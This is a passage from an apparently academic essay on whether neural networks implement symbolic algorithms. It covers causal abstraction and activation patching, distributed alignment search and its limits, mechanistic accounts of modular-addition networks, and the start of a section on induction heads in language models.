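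The evidence is also narrow, because the researchers made these edits across whole inputs in only one large model, and a simple symbolic program could do each of the tasks perfectly. Several rival schemes for encoding structure in vectors are special cases of the DISCOVER formula, so a good fit does not show which one a network uses. Trained networks also often fail with familiar words in new positions. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce compositional codes only for the combinations it includes.

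DISCOVER describes the vectors but not the steps that produce or use them. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a network multiplies fillers by roles, and they leave open how later layers use the vectors. A network could hold its inputs in tensor product form and still process them by steps that match no symbolic program. To show that it runs a particular algorithm, a researcher has to test the intermediate steps too.

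## When does a trained network count as running a particular algorithm?

We know the answer for some networks because someone built the algorithm into them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to fit what transformers can do. Each RASP variable is a sequence with one value per token. Elementwise instructions change each value separately, much as an MLP does. Select-aggregate instructions let each position pick out other positions and average their values, much as an attention head does.

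One of the programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given "xacx", an elementwise instruction marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. A select-aggregate instruction then averages these numbers over all positions up to the current one, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr works out how the program's operations depend on one another and which values each variable can take. It turns each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, assigns these to layers and sets the weights. It also gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. The compiled model for the "x" program has a residual stream of 14 numbers: twelve hold the input, one holds the marker and one holds the fraction. A researcher therefore knows where each variable is and how the output should respond to a change in it. Lindner and colleagues wanted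 such models as test cases for interpretability methods, because a method's findings can't be checked on a network whose algorithm is unknown. The compiled model may still differ slightly from the program, because its MLP blocks approximate numerical functions with straight-line segments.

A network that learns from examples is not compiled from a known program, so a researcher has to propose an algorithm and test whether the network runs it.

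### Swapping an intermediate result

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, x, y and z. It might compute x + y first and then add z, or compute y + z first and then add x. Both algorithms give the same answer, so we can't tell from the network's outputs alone which one it uses. We have to change something inside the network and see how that affects the output.

The standard experiment is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. To test whether a certain group of activations carries S, a researcher would:

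1. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), for which it answers 6.
2. Run it on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and record the activations that supposedly carry S. If the proposal is right, they represent 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the new answer with the algorithm's prediction. With S = 9 and z = 3, the algorithm predicts 12.

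If the network still answers 6, its later layers don't use these activations. If it answers 15, the activations carry the whole source input. An answer of 12 is consistent with the proposal but doesn't prove it. If the activations carried y + z instead, the swap would insert 11, and adding x = 1 would also give 12. The source input (4, 5, 9) separates the two proposals, because the first gives 12 and the second gives 15. Researchers therefore run many swaps with different inputs.

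Just finding S in the activations would be weaker evidence, because some units might track x + y perfectly without any later layer using them. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) require that a representation carry information about something, that the system use this information, and that the representation can be wrong. A swap tests the second requirement directly. It also shows what a wrong value would look like, since the network in step 3 proceeds as if 1 + 2 were 9.

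Causal abstraction is the general theory behind these experiments. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules that compute some of them from others. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every permitted change i to the network,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Run(L_i) is the set of all values the network computes after the change. The function τ translates them into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the change into a change to the algorithm. The equation holds when we get the same result whether we change the network and then translate, or translate the change and then run the algorithm. This condition is stricter than Smolensky's definition of implementation, because the higher-level states must also change according to the program when an experimenter interferes with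 them.

Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation perfectly, so researchers report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. With N possible inputs and one source input per swap,

IIA = (1/N²) · Σ_b Σ_s [network's answer after the swap = algorithm's answer after the swap]

Here b runs over the base inputs and s over the source inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. If 930 of 1,000 swaps agree, the IIA is 0.93. In practice researchers sample the pairs. The score needs a baseline, because on a yes-or-no question a network unrelated to the proposed algorithm may agree with it about half the time.

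### Finding variables that no unit holds

The swap in step 3 assumes that S has its own activations. In a distributed representation, the same units may carry both S and z, so replacing the activation of any of them disturbs both. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units hold the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the sum of their activations exceeds 1.8.

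Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If the network runs an algorithm with separate variables for p and q, copying p from the source will change the answer to "true".

| State of the network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| Base with unit 1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
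| Base with p from the source, after undoing the rotation | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Swapping unit 1 fails because each unit holds a mixture of p and q. Rotating the pair back by 20 degrees puts p and q on separate axes. If the researcher then copies the value on the first axis and restores the rotation, the network gives the predicted answer.

In the Ann and Bill code from the previous section, new axes at 45 degrees to the two columns also separate the two people. So this test still applies even if concepts are patterns over many units, as Smolensky proposed.

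In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it by distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions that each variable should occupy. The algorithm supplies the correct answer for each of many swaps. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, while the network's weights stay fixed, until the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. Researchers had previously tested groups of units by brute force. Boundless DAS, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies to the language model Alpaca, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

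### Two tests on trained networks

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a task that psychologists have used to study relational reasoning. The network receives four objects and must output whether the first two stand in the same relation as the last two. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does, but "false" for (A, B, C, C), where only one does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. A small feed-forward network solved the task perfectly, even for objects that weren't in its training data.

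DAS aligned this algorithm with the network's first layer at an IIA of 1.00, while the best brute-force choice of units reached 0.60. The match was much worse in the second layer and near chance in the third. A rival algorithm, which stores the first object and does the rest of the computation in the final step, scored near 0.5 in every layer. These scores are the best of three runs, and the researchers measured them on the same swaps they used to train the rotation.

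Geiger and colleagues also checked for something an ordinary swap can't detect. In the addition example, the swapped activations might carry x and y separately instead of their sum, S. Copying 4 and 5 into the base run would give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 in either case. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can look for a part of the activations that carries x alone, since copying only that part would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Geiger and colleagues searched the equality network in the same way and found no part that carried the first object. They concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm".

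The same check changed their interpretation of a second network, the language model BERT. They used it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. A variable for "the first word entails the second" reached an IIA of 1.00. But the activations that seemed to encode this variable split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. At that point, BERT was still representing the two words and had not yet computed the relation between them.

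In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), Grant and colleagues used DAS to compare several algorithms for a counting task. They trained networks to read a series of tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. One candidate algorithm counts up during the first phase and down during the second. Another keeps a separate count for each phase and stops when the two are equal. A third keeps no running total. At each step it goes back over all the tokens, adds 1 for each token in the original series, subtracts 1 for each response token, and stops when the sum is zero.

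Recurrent networks matched the first program, while small transformers recomputed the total as in the third, even though both got more than 99% of trials right. This supports Rumelhart and McClelland's view that systems with the same outputs can differ at the algorithmic level. Alignments ranged from very close to approximate to failed, depending on the architecture and on seemingly minor details of the task. Grant and colleagues call the counts in the recurrent networks "symbol-like" because they showed signs of being continuous rather than fully discrete.

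### Can any network run any algorithm?

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already argued that, on a naive definition of implementation, almost any physical object implements any program. A rock passes through a series of states as the sun warms it. If we are free to label the first state "step 1 of the chess program", the next "step 2" and so on, the rock counts as running the program. David Chalmers replied that an object implements a program only if its parts correspond to the parts of the program's state and affect one another as the program requires, including in situations that never arise. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. The rock fails it because changing one of its states would not lead to the state that the program prescribes.

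The worry returns if we are free to choose how to translate the network's states. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example based on the equality task. One circuit computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four inputs. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but we can always work that out from the final answer and whether the first pair matches. If we redescribe the circuit using this derived value, we lose no information, and the circuit appears to compute both matches and compare them. But changing "the first pair matches" in the new description requires replacing two of the real circuit's rules at once. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, and they regard the choice of class as a substantive question.

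Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the choice is crucial. DAS normally permits only rotations. They considered what would happen if the translation, which they call an alignment map, could be any invertible function on a layer's activations, however contorted. Their theorem says that any network is then perfectly aligned with any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

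- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Each layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

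The addition example shows roughly why the theorem holds. Since each layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can calculate S from them and place it on its own axis, with everything else about the input on the remaining axes, even if the network never adds x and y at that point. Now the researcher copies S = 9 from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3). No real input produces this combination, because 1 + 2 is not 9. The map must turn it back into activations, and nothing restricts which ones. By the third assumption, some activations make the later layers output 12, so a map built to produce those activations makes the swap succeed.

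The second and third assumptions are the least secure. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost always keep information about their input if they compute with unlimited precision, but real computers round numbers. The researchers also acknowledge that some architectures can't produce every output, though language models seem to do so in practice.

They also tested whether such maps can be learned, using a flexible but invertible neural network as the map. On the equality task, the two matches had seemed to be located in the first layer when the map was restricted to rotations. With the flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, and it exceeded 80% even when the network under study had random weights. IIA stayed at about 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object, which they attribute to the map's limited capacity.

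They repeated the experiment with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names. Only the larger models learn this task, yet the flexible map aligned all of them with the algorithm perfectly before any training. A network with random weights has no algorithm for finding the recipient, so a perfect score with this map is not evidence that a network runs the algorithm. These experiments also go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

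### Restricting the translation

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. There is some reason to expect a network's variables to be encoded linearly, since each unit and attention head starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so a later layer can easily use information that a weighted sum recovers. Linear maps also gave sensible results in the Pythia experiments, where the accuracy of the linear alignment rose roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's own as the model learned the task. But the alignment's accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's, so the linear map may also have been learning part of the task. Some networks also use nonlinear codes. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store each symbol in a sequence as a direction and its position as the size of the vector along that direction. A test that allows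 only linear maps could miss such a variable, while a permissive test accepts variables that aren't there, which is the dilemma in the 2025 paper's title.

Linear maps can also mislead by joining two unrelated directions in a network into what looks like a single variable, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Their thought experiment starts with a normal English model and adds a unit that records the gender of a sentence's subject but affects nothing. For example, let g be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and let n be −1 if the model is going to use a singular verb and 1 for a plural. The same state can be described with two new coordinates, u = g + n and v = g. "The man" has g = −1 and n = −1, so u = −2 and v = −1. "The woman" has g = 1 and n = −1, so u = 0 and v = 1. Copying u from the woman's run into the man's gives u = 0 and v = −1. This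 translates back to g = −1 and n = 1, so the verb changes from "is" to "are". The model appears to make verbs plural after feminine subjects, but the subject's gender has no effect on the verb.

They found such cases in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. One was the absurd rule about gender and verbs, in a Pythia model. Another was a plausible rule for adding two-digit numbers in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, where the supposed variable recorded whether the units digits produce a carry. Copying "no carry" into the run for 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind succeeded. But deleting the two dimensions that supposedly held the variable lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model makes little use of the variable that the swaps seemed to reveal, though it isn't conclusive,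 because models can sometimes compensate for deletions. The paper proves that linear maps can always create such features if the two directions separate the relevant states cleanly enough, and it proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

A second reply is to prefer the alignment that achieves a high score with the simplest map. The flexible maps that aligned untrained models had many layers, while simpler ones worked only after training. But nobody has a principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are small models that try to read a variable from a network's activations, and never settled it. Comparing the score with that of an untrained network is at least a useful check. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that even rotations could raise the IIA of a random network if its layers were vastly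 wider than its input.

The most promising reply is to test alignments on new inputs. The map in the theorem is an extreme case of overfitting, since it relies on exact knowledge of the network and every input. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on the name task with one set of names and tested it with another, and the IIA was low. The test has to vary something that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as which names appear, because their maps had already succeeded on new inputs of the same kind in untrained networks. An algorithm with variables makes predictions for any names, and a map that has only memorised particular states will fail to match them.

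### What a successful match leaves open

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that several algorithms can be aligned well with the same network, and that one algorithm can be aligned well with different parts of it. Some algorithms also can't be told apart by swaps. A counting program that adds an extra 1 and immediately subtracts it at every step behaves exactly like one that doesn't, whatever we do to the count, so Grant and colleagues treat such programs as the same. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match of the general kind defined above needn't locate the variables. Researchers have to require separately that each variable have its own part of the network.

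The test also doesn't require the algorithm to be Classical. Causal abstraction works with any set of variables and rules, including Fodor and Pylyshyn's toy machine of labelled nodes. A network could match that machine in every swap without containing any representation that has parts. The addition algorithm is definite and testable, but S = 9 doesn't contain 4 or 5 as parts, and 3 and 6 would give the same value.

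This complicates Geiger and colleagues' claim that the equality network runs a symbolic algorithm. The network detects sameness in objects it has never seen, which critics of connectionism thought would be hard for networks. But the evidence that it represents sameness abstractly is that researchers couldn't divide the representation into parts for the individual objects. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's first condition, a representation with no meaningful parts is atomic. So the network may be running a precise algorithm over a few atomic yes-or-no variables, which is not enough to show that it has a Classical architecture. To show that, researchers would need to successfully edit the parts of complex representations, as McCoy and colleagues tried to do in GPT-OSS.

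A high score also doesn't show that the match is exact. IIA depends on the inputs the researcher chose and usually compares only the network's top answer, so it can be perfect even when the probabilities differ. When it is below 1, we can describe the failures in two ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that matches the equality algorithm except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. We could say that it runs the equality algorithm and misrepresents that pair, or we could write a second algorithm that includes the exception and matches the network perfectly. By their definition the network strictly implements only the second, but they think the first may explain more because it is simpler and may predict better. Smolensky's distinction between implementing a theory and refining it depends on the same choice. An implementational theorist would need the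 simple algorithm to be exactly right, and can't rescue it by adding an exception for every mistake, because the list of exceptions would then account for behavior that Smolensky explained by the weights.

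## Is the precise algorithm found in modular-addition networks a symbolic one?

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero on reaching a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks treat hours this way, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37, written (100 + 50) mod 113 = 37. The task has become a standard test case for reverse engineering neural networks because it is simple and, with this modulus, has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

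Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these questions. Each number is a single token with its own learned vector, so nothing in the input indicates that 100 has three digits or that 51 comes after 50. The network scores each of the 113 possible answers. After long training, it answered nearly all the remaining questions correctly, and Nanda and colleagues worked out how.

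### Turning numbers into angles

This network places the numbers around five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle of frequency k, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × kn/113. If k were 1, the numbers would go round once in order, like the hours on a clock face. When k is 41, each number sits about 131° further round than the one before it, so consecutive numbers are far apart.

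With w = 2πk/113, the procedure is:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for each frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
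4. The output weights add up these values over all the frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

For a = 100 and b = 50 at k = 1, the number 100 is at 318.6°, with a cosine of 0.75 and a sine of −0.66. The number 50 is at 159.3°, with a cosine of −0.94 and a sine of 0.35. In step 2, the new cosine is 0.75 × (−0.94) − (−0.66) × 0.35 = −0.47, and the new sine is 0.88. These are the cosine and sine of 117.9°, the angle for 37. No step subtracts 113, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same place.

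The right answer always scores 1, since cos(0) = 1. At k = 1, the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998, so a little noise could make it outscore the right answer, but at k = 41 it scores only −0.65. At k = 41, the wrong answers 26 and 48 score 0.998 each because they sit next to 37 on that frequency's circle, but at k = 14 they both score −0.65. Each frequency thus rules out wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one at another frequency.

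| Frequency | Score of 37 | Score of 38 | Score of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

The right answer's score is well above those of the highest-scoring wrong answers, 53 and 21, which tie. These scores assume that the network weights the five frequencies equally, which is only roughly true.

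### How well the account fits

A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores across all questions and answers. For 433 of the 512 units in the MLP, a simple formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the unit's response. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce the weights that convert these units into scores with an error of under 0.55%.

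A formula can fit well and still omit something the network needs. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced parts of the network with the formulas, or removed parts, and measured the loss, which rises as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
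| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the scores with the weighted sum of cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's output | 5.27 |

Most of the simplified versions do better than the original network, so what the account omits seems to be mainly noise. But this difference in performance also means that the account doesn't describe the network exactly.

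Training provides further evidence. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training questions early on, but it failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it suddenly began to answer them correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked it with two measures based on their account. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed.

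For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising answers without using the circles. Excluded loss then rose until about pass 9,400 as the network came to depend on the five frequencies, although its ordinary loss barely changed on either the training questions or the others. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. The network therefore answered the same training questions first from something like a table and later by a procedure, and its answers to them did not reveal the change.

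Researchers derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, a limitation that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes as typical. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come. Similar mechanisms turn up in very different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a model trained on images also adds by combining periodic features through trigonometric identities.

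### The clock and the pizza

The identities in step 2 multiply a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b. Attention can do this because a head's attention shares depend on the input and multiply the values it copies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what a network does if its attention shares are constant, so that it can only add the two vectors before the MLP. They called Nanda and colleagues' procedure the clock and found another procedure, which they called the pizza.

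The pizza procedure takes the point halfway between a and b on each circle. For 100 and 50 at k = 1, this point lies at 238.9°, only 0.18 of the way from the centre to the edge. For 75 and 75, which have the same sum, it lies at the same angle but on the edge. For 30 and 7, which add up to 37 without wrapping round, it lies at 58.9°, directly opposite. All pairs with the answer 37 therefore fall on one line through the centre, and pairs with other answers fall on other lines. The network has to identify the line while ignoring which side of the centre the point is on. For this it needs something like an absolute value, which the MLP's units can easily supply. The scores are

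clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. When a = 100 and b = 50, the factor is 0.18 at k = 1 but 0.90 at k = 41, so one frequency can compensate where another is weak.

Zhong and colleagues tested these predictions on networks that add modulo 59. When they isolated one circle at a time in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. With only one circle left, this network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between a and b. A standard transformer was equally accurate at every difference. When they varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and some seemed to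 use pizza on some circles and clock on the rest.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones had number vectors that passed a strict test for lying on circles. Some of the others had vectors that lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for future study.

### One algorithm or several?

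McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out a single algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

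A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate remainder classes, each a set of numbers that sit close together on one circle. In the running example, the neighbours of 37 at k = 41 go up in elevens (15, 26, 37, 48, 59), while at k = 14 they go up in eights (21, 29, 37, 45, 53). Only 37 is in both lists. Units at each frequency respond to such a set, and the output layer combines the sets.

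This account predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this in clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks preferred frequencies that give exact remainder classes. The researchers compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of links that stays the same whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a linked list or a queue.

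Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that trained networks use the clock at all. They examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the signals arriving at the MLP formed a filled disc, as the pizza procedure requires. If attention had already added the angles, the signals would have formed a circle, with all input pairs that have the same sum at the same point. The team also trained several hundred networks of their own, and those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable on this measure from those with learned attention. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

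Much of Nanda and colleagues' evidence is compatible with this conclusion. They found the cosine and sine of the summed angle in the MLP's output, but the pizza procedure puts them there too, so this finding doesn't show whether attention or the MLP did the adding. However, Zhong and colleagues' two networks produced different patterns in their final scores, and a shared first stage doesn't explain that difference. Researchers haven't settled on one account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), for instance, still describes Nanda and colleagues' network as running the clock procedure.

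A similar dispute arose over networks that learned to combine elements of other groups, such as rearrangements of a list. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account to these networks and concluded that they all used one family of algorithms but learned different features. According to McCracken and colleagues, a later team studied the rearrangement networks under the same conditions and found a different algorithm, based on exact classes similar to those in the remainder theorem.

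The number of algorithms depends partly on how much detail we include in the definition of each one. If "add the angles and compare them with each candidate" is the algorithm, clock and pizza are both versions of it. If the way the network adds the angles matters, they are different algorithms, and we can tell them apart by which questions a damaged network gets wrong. Rumelhart and McClelland thought psychologists should use this kind of evidence to choose between theories at the algorithmic level. A more abstract algorithm covers more networks but predicts less about each one. McCracken and colleagues' template, for example, doesn't predict which pairs of numbers a particular network will find hard.

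*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that several algorithms aligned with the same network, which suggests that such disputes will be common. The rival accounts of modular addition, though, agree on the features that matter for the symbolic question. In all of them, the network represents numbers by periodic waves or positions on circles and uses nothing like a digit or a carry.

### A formal account that is not in everyday terms

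On a strong reading, Smolensky's hypothesis 8c means that nothing much simpler than the full list of units and weights can precisely describe a network's intuitive processing. The modular-addition network is a counterexample to that reading. The four steps above fit on half a page and describe patterns spread over hundreds of units, and replacing the network's parts with the formulas seems to lose little of value.

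Smolensky could reply that the description is subconceptual by his own definition, because people who add modulo 113 think of digits, carries and subtracting 113. The nearest familiar idea is the clock face, which corresponds to k = 1, a frequency this network doesn't use. On this view, the precise account lies below the everyday concepts, as 8c predicts. But this reply makes the hypothesis easy to satisfy, since any exact but unfamiliar procedure would count in its favour. It also gives up the idea, which many readers took from the subsymbolic view, that the lower level consists of soft interactions with no neat formula.

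He could also say that the account is only approximately true, and that the units explain why. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in a simpler network with a modulus of 23. Each unit responds to one frequency and adds to the scores both the right signal and errors that vary by unit. When there are many units with evenly spread phases, most of the errors cancel. In the paper's idealised network, the only errors left are two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, each about half as high as the true one. For 100 + 50 with a modulus of 113, these would fall on 87 and 100.

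Smolensky's comparison with physics called for this kind of derivation. The lower-level theory shows why the higher-level description ("the network picks out a + b") holds, and where it would begin to fail. But the details of the units matter less than one might expect. When He and colleagues trained a network with one non-linear function in its units and then swapped in others, accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with the cube. Networks with different units can therefore run the same procedure, as long as the function has the right symmetry.

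One exception doesn't refute 8c, and its defenders might point to the many networks in Zhong and colleagues' experiments whose procedures nobody has explained. That argument is risky, because researchers may only have tried to describe those networks in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use nearly every frequency, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the pattern becomes simple when the numbers are reordered by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. With a modulus of 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵, so 6 × 5 is 3⁸, which equals 3² = 2 because powers of 3 repeat every six steps. The multiplication networks add such exponents on circles, much as the addition networks add numbers.

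### An algorithm without symbols that have parts

The recovered procedure isn't Classical in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense either, because its representations have no meaningful parts. The input numbers are atomic tokens. Once the network has added them, what matters for the answer is the position of 37 on each of the five circles, and 100 + 50, 75 + 75 and 30 + 7 all lead to that position. (In the pizza procedure the strength of the signal also varies with the difference between a and b, but neither number is a part of it.)

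*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* explains why the parts of a representation matter to the Classical view. If a system represents a relation between three things symbolically, it can use the form of that representation to draw other conclusions, for instance that something stands in that relation to the other two. Someone who has written "(100 + 50) mod 113 = 37" can conclude that some number added to 50 gives 37 mod 113. The angle that represents 37 doesn't support this inference.

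One might count the five angles as the parts. But they all represent the same number, unlike the parts of "A and B".

The procedure does better on Fodor and Pylyshyn's other condition, that operations should apply whatever the content. The same formula works for any two numbers, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) presents the circuit as an early example of a general, content-independent mechanism. But a mechanism can be general in this way without using symbols. A circular slide rule multiplies any two numbers on its scale by adding angles. Someone can write that procedure down in symbols, but the instrument has no expressions inside it. The network likewise carries out a precise algorithm, at least to a close approximation, without manipulating symbol structures.

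The network doesn't implement the familiar symbolic program, which adds 100 and 50, finds that 150 is too large, and subtracts 113 to get 37. By Smolensky's definition, implementing it would require one state that stands for 150 and a later one that stands for 37. But the network represents numbers as points on circles, and 150 and 37 are the same point on every circle, so a state made up of these points would be the same for both numbers.

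A Classical theorist could answer that modular addition may be a single basic operation of a larger symbolic machine, like a processor's "add" instruction. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) describes the general argument that how a network performs such an operation need not affect psychological theory. This answer is consistent, but it treats the network as part of a Classical system that nobody has shown to exist here.

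Griffiths and colleagues suggest another position, in which symbolic theories belong at the computational level even if subsymbolic ones are right at the algorithmic level. Modular addition is a symbolic system with exact rules, which all the training questions follow. We couldn't explain why the network's waves line up on 37 without mentioning those rules. This position keeps symbols in the explanation, contrary to the eliminative view, but drops the claim that the network runs a symbolic program.

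The strongest Classical answer is that modular addition doesn't require constituent structure. The order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, so a network can add the vectors for a and b without losing any information it needs. By contrast, adding the word vectors for "Ann saw Bill" would lose the information about who saw whom. A network that adds numbers without using constituents might still need them to process sentences, which is the kind of ability Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about.

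## Do language models bind variables and apply abstract rules?

Variable binding is a temporary link between a value and a variable or position, such as the link between Ann and the role of the one who sees. Computer programs depend on it. The instruction "x = 7" gives x a value that later instructions can use, and those instructions work the same way if x is 8. Researchers have recently found mechanisms in language models that seem to do something similar, which is the strongest evidence for the implementational view.

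A Classical rule must apply in the same way whatever the content. A rule such as "return the value of x" also doesn't specify where x appears or how much text surrounds it. If a model runs such a rule, its mechanism should therefore work equally well for any item, at any position, in a text of any length.

### Copying any token

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the current token is A and an earlier A was immediately followed by B. The head attends to that B and raises its score as the next token. Given "kettle purple … kettle", it predicts "purple".

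In small models this takes two heads in successive layers. The first adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the stream at "purple" also records "kettle". The second is the induction head. At the second "kettle", it uses the current token as its query, finds the match at "purple" and copies "purple".

Researchers look for induction heads by giving a model a random series of tokens and then the same series again. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the repeat only by copying. A head counts as an induction head if the share of its attention on the token it should copy reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, *Copy-Paste Language Models* reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

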